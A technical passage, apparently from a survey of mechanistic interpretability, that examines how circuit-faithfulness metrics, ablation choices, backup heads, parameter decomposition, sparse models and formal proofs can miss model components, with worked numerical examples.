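Scrubbing can change a model's individual predictions without changing its average loss. If the model gives the right answer a probability of 90% on one prompt and 10% on another, and scrubbing swaps the two, the average loss is unchanged and the score is 100%, even though both predictions are very different. Comparing the scrubbed outputs with the model's own outputs on each prompt would show this.

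The strict version of causal scrubbing also takes a lot of compute, because it gives each path from input to output its own copy of the computation. In each layer of GPT-2 small, a path can go through one of 12 heads or bypass them, and then go through the MLP or around it. That gives 26 options per layer and about $10^{17}$ paths through the 12 layers. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) note in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* that the method is often intractable for this reason, and they left such experiments out of their comparison.

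### Scores for attribution graphs

Attribution graphs have error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, so an analyst can calculate how much of the output traces back to them. Let $A_{v,u}$ be the direct effect of node $u$ on node $v$. The calculation ignores signs and scales the effects so that each node's inputs sum to one, then adds up paths of every length:

$$\hat A_{v,u} = \frac{|A_{v,u}|}{\sum_{u'} |A_{v,u'}|}, \qquad B = \hat A + \hat A^2 + \hat A^3 + \cdots$$

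$B_{t,u}$ is then the total influence of node $u$ on the output logit $t$. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts at the prompt's token embeddings rather than at an error node:

$$\text{replacement} = \sum_{e\,\in\,\text{embeddings}} B_{t,e}$$

The completeness score looks at one step at a time. (It has nothing to do with the completeness of a circuit.) Let $f_v$ be the share of node $v$'s input that doesn't come from error nodes. The score is the average of $f_v$, weighted by each node's influence on the output, with the output itself given a weight of one:

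$$\text{completeness} = \frac{\sum_v B_{t,v}\, f_v}{\sum_v B_{t,v}}$$

Completeness is nearly always much higher than the replacement score. For example, suppose a chain runs from a token through four features to the output, and each node after the token gets 90% of its input from the node before it and 10% from an error node. Completeness is 0.90, but the replacement score is only $0.9^5 = 0.59$, because that is the fraction of the influence on the output that traces back through all five steps to the token.

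Recent measurements closely resemble this chain. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, November 2026) compared four cross-layer transcoders for Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters. The paper's new design lets each token use 360 features in total, divided freely among the layers. It had the best scores, 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness. The other three scored 0.577 to 0.589 and 0.889 to 0.897, respectively. So even in the best graphs, 38% of the influence on the output begins at an error node, which the completeness score alone does not show.

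A graph can also score high despite omissions that its error nodes don't capture. The scores measure influence within the graph, so anything the analyst froze or left out can't lower them. A transcoder that reproduces the activations exactly, but through the wrong steps, has no error and scores 1.

Ignoring signs can also hide an error node's decisive effect. Suppose two features contribute +5.0 and −4.8 to a logit, and an error node contributes +0.3. The formula ignores signs, so it attributes 97% of the input to features. But the features nearly cancel, leaving a contribution of 0.2, so the error node supplies 0.3 of the net 0.5.

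The scores don't track reconstruction very closely either. The transcoder with the second-highest replacement score had the worst reconstruction, leaving 32% of the variance unexplained. Zhuo and colleagues attribute its high score to its larger number of active features (452 per token), which give influence more routes that avoid error nodes. Their own transcoder left 27% of the variance unexplained on average, and considerably more in the middle layers.

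The scores also depend on the choice of prompts. Zhuo and colleagues kept 100 prompts on which the model was right and the next token was rare, hard to predict and absent from the earlier text. This is a sensible way to avoid trivial cases, but the scores don't apply to wrong answers or to copying a name from earlier in the sentence, as the Mary-and-John circuit does. In both training and evaluation, they also discarded tokens with extremely large activations. Nearly all of these were the first token of a sequence, which many attention heads rely on.

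### Bounding what a search has missed

In large models, an analyst can miss important components before computing any of these scores, when choosing which components to examine. A 1,024-token prompt involves 2.7 billion neuron activations in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and testing each one exactly would take a separate run. Attribution patching avoids these runs by estimating effects from gradients, but its estimate is sometimes close to zero for a component that matters. This happens, for instance, when an attention weight is so close to 0 or 1 that a small change to its inputs barely affects it, though a large change would.

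Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, improved the estimates and added a check on the components that the estimates rank as unimportant. They include each such component in a random subset with some fixed probability, patch the whole subset with activations from another prompt, and record the effect. After many subsets, the estimate for a component $n$ is a difference between two averages:

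$$\hat I(n) = \text{average effect of subsets with } n \;-\; \text{average effect of subsets without } n$$

For example, an analyst might dismiss three components, X, Y and Z, whose true effects are 0.1, 0 and 0.5.

| Subset patched | Effect |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Y and Z | 0.5 |
| X and Z | 0.6 |
| X and Y | 0.1 |

The subsets with Z average 0.55 and those without it average 0.05, so the estimate for Z is 0.5, which is correct. The same four runs also give 0.1 for X and 0 for Y. With three components, this saves no runs over testing each one separately, but because every run gives information about every component, it saves more runs as the number of components grows.

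Measurements are noisy, so Kramár and colleagues turn the estimates into an upper bound on the missed effects. For each dismissed component, they test the hypothesis that its true effect is at least $\theta$, and they look for the smallest $\theta$ at which they can reject this for every component with, say, 99% confidence. The analyst can then report at that confidence level that no dismissed component has an effect above $\theta$. In one test on Pythia-12B, they set aside the 1,024 top-ranked components, and the check found the largest missed effect fairly early. In another test, there was no large missed effect, and the bound kept falling as they took more samples.

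The bound applies only to single components. A million components with effects below 0.001 could still have a large combined effect, so the analyst should also remove all of them together. The bound also concerns an average over prompts, so it can miss a component that acts on only one prompt.

The random-subset estimate also assumes that the effect of a subset is roughly the sum of its members' effects. If X and Y are backups for each other, with no effect alone but a joint effect of 0.8, each will get an estimate of about 0.4 when each subset contains half the components. These estimates are wrong as individual effects, but the analyst can still use them as a sign that X and Y may matter. A backup for a component the analyst did examine is harder to detect, because the random subsets leave the examined components intact and the backup is never needed.

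### Zero, average or borrowed values

Every figure so far depends on what replaces the removed activations. Miller and colleagues list six choices that define an ablation: how finely to divide the model, whether to cut whole components or single connections, what value to substitute, which token positions to change, whether to destroy a good run or repair a bad one, and whether to change the circuit or everything else. The seven earlier studies they reviewed each made a different combination of these choices.

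The Mary-and-John circuit's score of 87% isn't stable under such changes. Miller and colleagues got scores above 100% and below 0% with other reasonable methods. When they cut connections instead of whole heads, at the positions specified in the circuit, the median score was well over 100%. They consider this method the closest match to what Wang and colleagues had claimed. A score over 100% means that the circuit favors the right name more strongly than the full model does, so the removed parts must, on balance, have reduced that preference.

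The score even depends on whether we average before or after dividing. Suppose the model's lead is 4.0 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, and the circuit's is 3.0 and 1.0. If we average the leads first, the circuit recovers 2.0/2.25, or 89%. If we calculate a percentage for each prompt and then average them, 75% and 200% give 138%. Miller and colleagues also found a large spread between prompts, with a few scores in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can match a model well on average but badly on most individual prompts.

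When an analyst tests a component by replacing its output, the replacement value determines which part of the component's work the test can detect. Setting the output to zero removes everything, including constants that later layers rely on, and may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use. Using an average, or a value from another prompt, keeps the model closer to its normal state but preserves whatever is the same on every prompt, so the test can't detect that part.

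Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, so the right answer isn't in doubt. One of its connections carries only the positions of the tokens. Replacing its value with the value from another prompt changes nothing, because the positions are the same, but setting it to zero breaks the program. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit only under the second test, though neither result is wrong. Replacing values with averages or with values from similar prompts is unreliable for an auditor who suspects that a model has the same bias on every prompt, because the replacements preserve that bias.

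Removing components from a good run and restoring them in a bad run give different results whenever the components depend on one another. If either of two heads can do a job, removing one from a good run has no effect, but restoring one in a bad run fixes it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) ranked attention heads both ways in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. The rankings were almost identical (a correlation of 0.996) on a grammar task where the two prompts differ by one word. On the Mary-and-John task with unrelated replacement names, the correlation was 0.51 in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium.

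### How far an ablation pushes

In October 2026, Ahmad and colleagues proposed a way to put different substitutes on one scale. They use pairs of prompts with opposite answers, such as a true and a false version of one statement. If a neuron's activation is $a$ on the first prompt and $a'$ on its partner, then substituting the value $v$ amounts to a dose of

$$\lambda = \frac{2(m - v)}{a' - a}, \qquad m = \frac{a + a'}{2}$$

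A dose of 1 leaves the neuron alone, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives it the partner's value.

The same ablation can give a neuron very different doses on different pairs of prompts. Suppose a neuron has activations of 6 and 2 on one pair, and 5 and 4 on another. If the dose is scaled so that each pair's higher activation is 1 and its lower activation is −1, setting the neuron to zero is a dose of −2 for the first pair and −9 for the second, far outside any activation it has on those prompts. Setting it to an average of 4 is a dose of 0 for the first pair but −1 for the second, where 4 is the neuron's value for the opposite answer.

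Between −1 and 1, the response was simple. Ahmad and colleagues studied 81 neurons and other directions that come after the ones carrying most of the verdict. In 68 of them, the contribution to the verdict changed with the dose along a line of reliable slope:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

The slope was negative in 52 of the 68 cases, so the part supported the verdict more as the main signal weakened. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at two new doses well. The response leveled off past −1, which is another reason to be careful with zeros.

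Ahmad and colleagues conclude that self-repair, apart from what normalization contributes, comes from opposing parts that are always present rather than from a reaction to damage. An ablation only removes what those parts were opposing. The observations that suggest dormant backups can also come from a head whose contribution changes linearly with the main signal. For example, a head with an own contribution of 0.5 and a slope of −0.5 contributes nothing in the intact model, so it would look dormant to anyone who tested it only there, but it contributes 0.5 when the main signal is removed and 1.0 when the signal is reversed.

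A real switch's response would stay flat under small doses and then jump. On the Mary-and-John circuit, seven of the ten heads that the researchers could test this way responded linearly, all with negative slopes. This favors their account for most of those heads, but the sample is small, and their main experiments cover only one true-or-false task.

### Finding backups by removing the main component first

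On either account, a test of the intact model will miss these heads. Gong and colleagues prove a strong version of this: a perfectly dormant backup and a useless component can look identical in every measurement of their activations, gradients and individual ablations. Conditional co-ablation, the method behind their growth figures for the backup heads, therefore compares a candidate $u$'s effect before and after removing a main set $S$:

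$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta z_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta z_u)$$

Here $\delta z_u$ is the change in the logits from removing $u$, $\delta z_{u|S}$ is the change from removing $u$ when $S$ has already been removed, and $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change, with more weight on tokens to which the model assigns higher probability. A component that matters equally in both cases scores zero.

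The researchers removed the three name mover heads in GPT-2 small and ranked the other 141 heads using several methods. The table shows how well each method separated the eight known backup heads from the rest, with 0.5 being the score expected from guessing.

| What the method measures | AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of each head in the intact model | 0.603 |
| Best gradient-based score in the intact model | 0.665 |
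| Effect of each head after removing the name movers | 0.758 |
| Growth in effect (co-ablation) | 0.941 |

As a control, Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 whose removal did damage most similar to removing the name movers. Removing these sets instead gave an average AUC of 0.40, so finding the backups depends on which heads are removed and not just on how badly the model is damaged.

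Adding the backups also fills part of a known gap in the circuit. To measure incompleteness, Gong and colleagues compared how much the circuit and the full model each lose when the name movers are removed. The difference was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.24 after adding the eight heads with the highest scores, and 0.50 after adding eight random heads. Adding the set from the simpler method in the third row of the table lowered the difference further, to 0.18. However, removing that set disturbed the model's other predictions much more than removing the real backups did, so it probably includes heads with other important functions.

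The evidence from other tasks is thinner. Across twelve tests on four mechanisms, the score agreed with direct measurements of repair in eleven, but the average rank correlation was only 0.12. Eight other models did better with the heads selected by the score than with random ones. Five of the eight also did better with them than with the next most obvious heads for the task. The analyst also has to supply the main set, so the method can find backups for a known mechanism but can't find an unnoticed one.

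### A ledger that doesn't add up

Backups are one reason why the effects of separate parts rarely sum to the effect of removing them together. Let $D(T)$ be the drop in performance after removing a set $T$. The interaction between two parts is whatever their separate effects fail to explain:

$$I(a,b) = D(a,b) - D(a) - D(b)$$

Larger groups have interactions of their own, defined as what remains after subtracting all the smaller terms. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the single effects and all the interactions add up exactly to the total. This follows from how the terms are defined, so it is no evidence that the explanation is right, but the sizes of the terms are informative.

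The numbers in the following example are invented. A model scores the right answer 4.0 higher than the next-best answer, and the analyst's circuit leaves out an n-gram table, the upper MLP layers and the bias terms.

| Removed | Drop | New interaction |
|---|---|---|
| N-gram table | 0.3 | |
| Upper MLP layers | 0.4 | |
| Bias terms | 0.1 | |
| Table and MLP layers | 2.0 | +1.3 |
| Table and biases | 0.4 | 0 |
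| MLP layers and biases | 0.3 | −0.2 |
| All three | 2.1 | +0.2 |

The omitted parts seem to account for 0.8, or 20% of the lead, when measured one at a time, but they account for 2.1, or more than half, when measured together. Most of the difference comes from the table and the MLP layers, probably because both store the same fact and either can supply it.

The circuit's share has the same problem. Suppose the lead falls by 3.5 when only the circuit is removed, by 2.1 when only the three omitted parts are removed, and by 4.0 when all of them are removed. By this measure, the circuit accounts for 87.5% of the behavior and the omitted parts for 52.5%, which adds up to 140%. The total exceeds 100% because the circuit and the omitted parts have an interaction of 4.0 − 3.5 − 2.1 = −1.6. As with models and scaffolds, no division into shares is correct when an interaction is this large.

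Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing all 144 attention heads from GPT-2 small lowered the right name's lead over the wrong name by 3.68. Removing only the circuit's 26 heads lowered it by more, because the other 118 heads push toward the wrong name when the circuit is gone.

Testing every combination of ten groups of parts would take 1,023 ablations. Testing each group, each pair and all ten together takes 56, and the analyst can report the remaining effect as a single total for interactions among three or more groups. If that total is large, the grouping obscures part of the computation, and the analyst needs to split or merge groups.

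For the invented model, an honest report of the gap could read as follows:

> When we set the n-gram table, upper MLP layers and biases to their average values over 500 similar prompts, the circuit kept 1.9 of the 4.0 lead (48%). Removing these parts one at a time accounts for 0.8 of the lost 2.1, and interactions among them account for the other 1.3. The embeddings, lower MLP layers and normalization ran normally throughout. We did not test the sampler or the retrieval store.

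The analyst should add the same figure for at least one other kind of ablation, along with the median and the worst prompts. Untested parts should stay in the ledger with a blank, because a zero would mean that someone had removed them and seen no effect.

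## Can an explanation be built so that nothing is left out?

Researchers have looked for explanations that can't omit a component unnoticed, so that analysts wouldn't have to measure the gaps afterward. Some researchers prove facts about a model's accuracy. Others split its weights into parts that add up to the original weights, or build models that are easier to analyze. Each approach has worked on small models, but each still sets some components aside.

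### Proving a model's accuracy

Anyone can prove how accurate a model is on a finite set of inputs by running it on all of them. That proof is exact, but it is long and requires no understanding of the model. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) looked for shorter proofs that rely on an explanation of how the model works. If the explanation doesn't cover part of the model, the proof must assume that this part does as much harm as it could, which they call a pessimal ablation. An unexplained part therefore either lowers the accuracy that the analyst can prove or, if the analyst checks it case by case, lengthens the proof.

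The test model reads four numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest. It has one attention head and no MLP layer, normalization or biases. The researchers trained 151 copies from different random starting points, which averaged 99.92% accuracy. The head attends more to larger numbers, and raising a number by 1 multiplies its share of attention by about 3.44. The head then copies whatever it attends to into the output. A direct path from the last number's embedding to the unembedding contributes little.

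On the input 39, 39, 39, 40, the 40 gets 3.44/(3.44 + 3), or 53% of the attention, and the three 39s share the other 47%. Copying a number raises its own logit about 21.7 above the others on average, so the logit for 40 ends up only about 1.5 above the logit for 39. The direct path adds values of around 2.5, which are small next to 21.7 but could reverse a lead of 1.5. The model probably gets this input right, but a proof that uses only the typical size of the direct path must count it as wrong. A longer proof that uses the path's actual values can count it as right.

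The table shows the average results for four of the proofs.

| Proof | Proven accuracy | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | about $2^{47}$ |
| Analyze attention, copying and the direct path separately, but check each exhaustively | 95.31% | about $2^{25}$ |
| Use the explanation to avoid going through every combination of three numbers | 70.2% | about $2^{21}$ |
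| The same, but without the averaging trick below | 34.9% | about $2^{21}$ |

Knowing how the model divides into paths cuts the computation needed for the proof by a factor of about four million, and lowers the accuracy it guarantees by less than five percentage points. The researchers achieve this reduction by proving that if this kind of model is right on certain simpler inputs, with at most three different numbers, it is also right on the original input.

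The averaging trick matters because two unexplained parts can have opposite effects. Suppose one part adds 10 to the right answer's lead when a certain token is A and subtracts 10 when it is B. The other subtracts about 10 for A and adds about 10 for B, varying by up to 1 depending on a different token. Together they never reduce the lead by more than 1, but a proof that adds their separate worst cases gives a lower bound of −10 − 11 = −21 on their combined effect. Moving the second part's average for A and for B into the first part cancels the first part's effect. Only the variation of 1 remains, so the bound becomes −1.

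Some of these problems have no known trick. The head's attention scores depend on a product of the embedding, query and key matrices, and one simple pattern approximates that product well. But simplifying each matrix separately and assuming that the errors combine in the worst way gives an error bound orders of magnitude larger than the real error, so the proof guarantees nothing useful. Gross and colleagues suspect that in many networks there is no short explanation of why small errors don't build up.

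The proofs for this small model cover the components that most analyses skip, including the token embeddings, the position embeddings and the unembedding. Removing the effect of position on attention barely changes the model's accuracy, but the proof still has to bound that effect.

According to *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026), later work on group operations, a class of problems that includes modular addition, found that a more detailed explanation gave a tighter bound at the same proof length. The paper also outlines how to generate proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a learned dictionary whose features describe all of a model's layers at once. If the error after layer $l-1$ is at most $\varepsilon^{l-1}$, then after the next layer it is at most

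$$\varepsilon^l = K^l \varepsilon^{l-1} + \tau^l$$

where $K^l$ is the most that the layer can magnify a difference and $\tau^l$ is the new error that the dictionary introduces. With a magnification of 3 and a new error of 0.1 per layer, the bound is 4.0 after four layers and over 26,000 after twelve. The researchers got meaningful bounds for single MLP layers of a 33-million-parameter model, but not for the whole model. Their main outline also leaves out the embedding, the unembedding and the movement of information between positions.

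Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove a limit on how far a sparse autoencoder or transcoder can depart from the model when words are replaced with synonyms, which is narrower than proving that nothing is left out. They treat each layer separately because current verification software can't handle a full language model. For one layer of GPT-2, retraining the autoencoder with verification in mind lowered the certified gap between it and the model by about 90%. Even so, only 2 or 3 of the 20 strongest features provably stayed among the strongest when the wording changed. Some of this instability comes from the model, whose next token changed for 21% of single-word replacements. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a similar idea to certify statements about where an attention head attends for a bounded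 set of changes to the input.

### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition starts from the weights and writes each matrix as a sum of simpler ones. For example,

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

For the input (1, 1), the second part outputs zero and the first produces the whole output. For (1, −1), the reverse is true. We could also split the matrix into its two rows, which also add up to the original, but each input would then need both parts. The parts of a useful decomposition have to add up to the original, and any one input should need only a few simple ones.

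Attribution-based parameter decomposition set out these requirements in early 2025. Each of its parts was as large as the whole network. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) judged the method impractical because it required too much computation and was too sensitive to settings. Their replacement uses rank-one matrices, like the two in the example, that each read one direction and write one direction. It tests whether a part is needed on an input by removing random amounts of the parts that seem unnecessary.

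Random removal can miss parts that cancel. If one part adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5, removing both leaves the logit unchanged, even though removing either one alone would shift it by 5. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) therefore uses an optimizer to search for the most damaging combination of removals, in a method called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD).

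To make the parts add up exactly, VPD keeps whatever is left of each matrix as one more part:

$$\Delta = W - \sum_c u_c v_c^\top$$

As with error nodes, the match is exact by construction, so a good decomposition is one whose leftover has little effect on the model's output. In the four-layer language model that the researchers decomposed, discarding the leftover raised the loss only from 2.71 to 2.72. The decomposition had 9,972 parts in use, and the model needed an average of 205 of them at each token position.

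Braun and colleagues decomposed only the model's 24 attention and MLP matrices. This left out more than half of the model, because about 39 million of its 67 million parameters are in the table that serves as both embedding and unembedding. The omission may matter less for the embedding, because the table is already a sum of rank-one parts, one per row, and each token uses exactly one. But the unembedding uses every row at once, so it has no ready-made decomposition.

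The decomposition also breaks down under harder tests. When the model runs with only the parts judged necessary, its loss is between 2.94 and 3.02, a level the original model reached after about a tenth of its training. After 20 steps of searching for damaging removals, the KL divergence (a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ) between the resulting predictions and the original ones was 0.83. After 160 steps it was 25. Braun and colleagues note that a faithful decomposition needn't withstand every such attack, but it isn't clear how much robustness is enough.

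They also show how a small explanation can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. A search for a small set of parts that is enough to predict "her" finds six. Four carry the information that the princess is female, and two respond to the verb "lost". With only these parts switched on, the probability rises to 0.895, so the explanation seems to do better than the model. But when the optimizer selects which other parts to switch back on, and how strongly, the probability falls below 0.0005. The six parts can produce "her", but they don't suppress the pathways that lead to other words. With a set of 150 parts chosen to withstand this kind of search, the probability still drops to 0.443, so that set is incomplete too.

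VPD also handles always-active computation poorly, because it is trained to find parts that only some inputs need. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* wrote that VPD would have trouble separating several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them on every token. This could be a problem for an auditor who suspects a constant bias.

The announcement of VPD, narrated by LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), called the approach "more-or-less ready to be applied at scale". Two later comparisons are less encouraging. In August, *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) applied VPD to one matrix of GPT-2 small. In its original form, VPD stopped improving before it reproduced the model well enough for a fair comparison of circuits. In September, *Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli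 and Thai, 2026) tested whether a language model could pick out the one text that didn't activate a part from others that did. On a matrix from Gemma-2-2B, it succeeded 20% of the time for VPD, which is no better than guessing, and 62% for the paper's own method. Both papers tested VPD as a rival method and on single matrices, whereas its designers had tuned it for a whole model. Still, both results indicate that the original training objective works poorly in larger models.

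The newer methods are easier to scale partly because they don't require the parts to add up exactly to the original matrix. Yan and colleagues approximate each matrix by the product of two matrices whose entries are mostly zero, so each part has only a few connections. Cao and colleagues train their parts to reproduce a matrix's outputs on typical text. Neither method keeps what its parts don't capture.

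In the August comparison, Sparse Weight Decomposition reproduced a matrix as well as transcoders and a modified VPD did, with less than 1% of the data. It also reached the same circuit scores with fewer connections. Counting connections favors methods with sparse parts, since a single dense part of the GPT-2 matrix has up to 3,840 (3,072 inputs and 768 outputs), but Sparse Weight Decomposition generally needed fewer parts too. The researchers caution that its parts aren't unique and can change with the calibration text or the starting point.

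### Training sparse models

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained models in which most weights are exactly zero, including those in the token embeddings. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Neurons with so few connections are much easier to trace. For each of 20 simple tasks in Python code, they looked for the smallest circuit that could still do the task when everything else in the model was fixed at its average value. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model with the same loss.

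One circuit, with only 12 nodes and 9 connections, selects a single or double quotation mark to close a string. An early MLP layer builds two signals from the embeddings. One marks any opening quote, and the other is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening quote and copies the second to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

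Another circuit tracks how deeply a list is nested. The embedding of an opening bracket switches on a signal, and an attention head averages that signal over the text so far. Two open brackets among 8 tokens give an average of 0.25, but two among 40 give only 0.05, less than one bracket among 8. The researchers therefore predicted that the model would lose track of nesting in long lists. The complete sparse model did, which is good evidence for the explanation. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake.

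But a small circuit doesn't mean the rest of the model is readable. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) could describe the function of only 12–31% of weights in a single short description each. Fixing the other nodes at their averages also preserves any constant contribution they make, as in the Mary-and-John circuit.

The larger obstacle is the amount of computing that weight-sparse models need. Yan and colleagues cite an estimate of 100 to 1,000 times as much as ordinary models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues don't expect weight-sparse models to reach the frontier, and haven't yet kept them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

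They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an ordinary one. They trained the two models' representations to correspond through bridges, which are learned translators placed before every attention and MLP layer. One half of each bridge converts the ordinary model's vector into the sparse model's, and the other half converts it back. They also trained hybrids, which start in one model and finish in the other, to match the ordinary model's predictions. An analyst could then find a circuit in the sparse model and test it in the ordinary one. The results are still preliminary. Each bridge is a kind of sparse autoencoder, so it can lose information as other autoencoders do.

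Making an existing model sparse may take less training than building a sparse one from scratch. Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small with sparse products, leaving the embeddings, normalization, activation functions and unembedding unchanged. After brief retraining, the loss was 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a model trained sparse from scratch, and the whole process used less than 1% as much text. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made only attention sparse. They retrained a 7-billion-parameter model until it used 0.44% of its possible connections between tokens, which raised the loss from 2.25 to about 2.29. Across their experiments, the circuits for particular tasks needed up to four times fewer attention heads. Sparse attention makes it much easier to see which head moved a piece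 of information, but the MLP layers remain dense.

### Making a circuit that a solver can check

Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, modified a model the size of GPT-2 small so that a solver could check one of its circuits. A solver is a program that either proves a mathematical statement or finds a counterexample. Square roots, exponentials and products of unknown quantities are hard for solvers to handle, so Somani used attention and activation functions built from straight-line pieces, then removed the division from all 25 normalization steps, following Baroni and colleagues. Removing the division raised the loss by only 0.0087. With all three changes, the loss was 0.0716 higher than an ordinary model's, mostly because of the attention function.

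The products of queries and keys were still too hard for the solver, so Somani replaced the attention heads in the circuit with short programs that use the tokens and their positions to determine where to attend. The finished model's loss was about 0.11 above the ordinary model's. Like the circuit in the sparse model, the final circuit decides between a single and a double closing quote. It has three connections: from the embeddings to the first MLP layer, from that layer to one program, and from the program to the logits. For a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, the solver verified that the circuit always picks the right quote, that irrelevant text doesn't change its choice, and that every connection is necessary on half of the prompts.

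The checks also established how much the final vector can change before the choice does. If the right quote leads by $m$, and $u_y$ and $u_t$ are the unembedding rows for the right and wrong quotes, the choice is safe as long as no entry changes by as much as

$$\rho = \frac{m}{\sum_i |u_{y,i} - u_{t,i}|}$$

A lead of 2 and a total difference of 100 between the rows give a value of 0.02. The smallest value across the prompts was 0.0151. This simple formula works because Somani had removed normalization.

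The guarantee compares only two possible tokens on listed prompts, and Somani found a counterexample outside the list. It also concerns a circuit that Somani built, and the same model has another way to do the task. Before the programs were installed, the model still got 1,256 of the 1,280 answers right without the two attention heads that the programs would replace. In a much smaller model, retraining after a program was installed had restored performance by bypassing the program. To keep training from creating a new bypass in the larger model, Somani froze everything except the programs' output weights.

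The same approach didn't find a small, exact circuit for closing brackets, although the task is nearly identical. One small circuit was right on 255 of 256 new prompts. The single error would barely change an average score, but it rules out a proof that the circuit is exact. Somani found an exact circuit only by keeping all 144 attention heads.

### A proof covers a program, not its deployment

After removing the division, Somani merged the remaining fixed scales into the neighboring weights, which would not change the model's outputs in exact arithmetic. But the merged and unmerged models gave clearly different outputs in BF16, a 16-bit number format common in AI. When Somani computed the merge with 64-bit numbers and compared the models with 32-bit numbers, the largest difference between logits was 0.000066, and the top token was always the same. So the merge was correct, and the discrepancy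 came from rounding.

BF16 can represent 256 and 258 but not 257. If a computer rounds after every step, (256 + 1) + 1 gives 256, while 256 + (1 + 1) gives 258. Two algebraically equivalent programs can therefore behave differently on real hardware.

Somani's solver works with exact fractions, so its proof applies to a program that never rounds. In tests, this program's scores for the two quotes matched those of the ordinary software to within about $10^{-8}$, but this agreement was measured, not proved. A company that served the model in BF16 would be running a different program again. The safety margin might absorb the rounding, but someone would have to show this. A vector entry near 10 can be off by 0.03 in BF16, which is twice the smallest certified margin.

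OpenAI's digit-recognition network is an extreme case, because a proof in exact arithmetic would have missed its nonlinear computation entirely.

### Cost, size and what remains outside

| Approach | Cost | Largest model reached | What the guarantee leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compact proofs | A proof designed by hand for each task | One attention layer, reading four numbers | MLP layers and normalization |
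| VPD | Training a decomposition of the whole model | 67 million parameters | Embedding table and normalization; stronger adversarial tests |
| Sparse Weight Decomposition | Under 1% of the text that rival methods need | All of GPT-2 small's attention and MLP matrices; one matrix of a 27-billion-parameter model | An exact match; embeddings, normalization and unembedding |
| Weight-sparse training | 100 to 1,000 times the usual computing | Tens of millions of nonzero weights | Behavior outside the tested tasks; ordinary models, except through bridges |
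| Solver-checkable circuits | A modified model, with a loss about 0.11 higher | One circuit in a model the size of GPT-2 small | Other prompts and tokens; backup routes; rounding |

None of these experiments included an n-gram lookup table, a retrieval store or a tool. A lookup table would be the easiest to add because its rows are fixed numbers in the model's files. A proof could assume that every lookup returns the worst possible row, but with hundreds of millions of rows, that assumption would probably make the guarantee useless. The analyst would have to check which rows each prompt retrieves.

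How a proof can account for a retrieval store depends on where the retrieved material enters the system. In kNN-LM, the store can shift a token's probability only within fixed limits, so a proof about the network could be extended to cover any store contents. When a system pastes retrieved text into its prompt, that text could in the worst case be anything, so a useful guarantee would have to restrict what the store may contain. The guarantee would lapse if someone added a document that broke the restriction. Similarly, a proof about a system with a calculator would have to assume that the calculator is correct or include a separate proof of its code.
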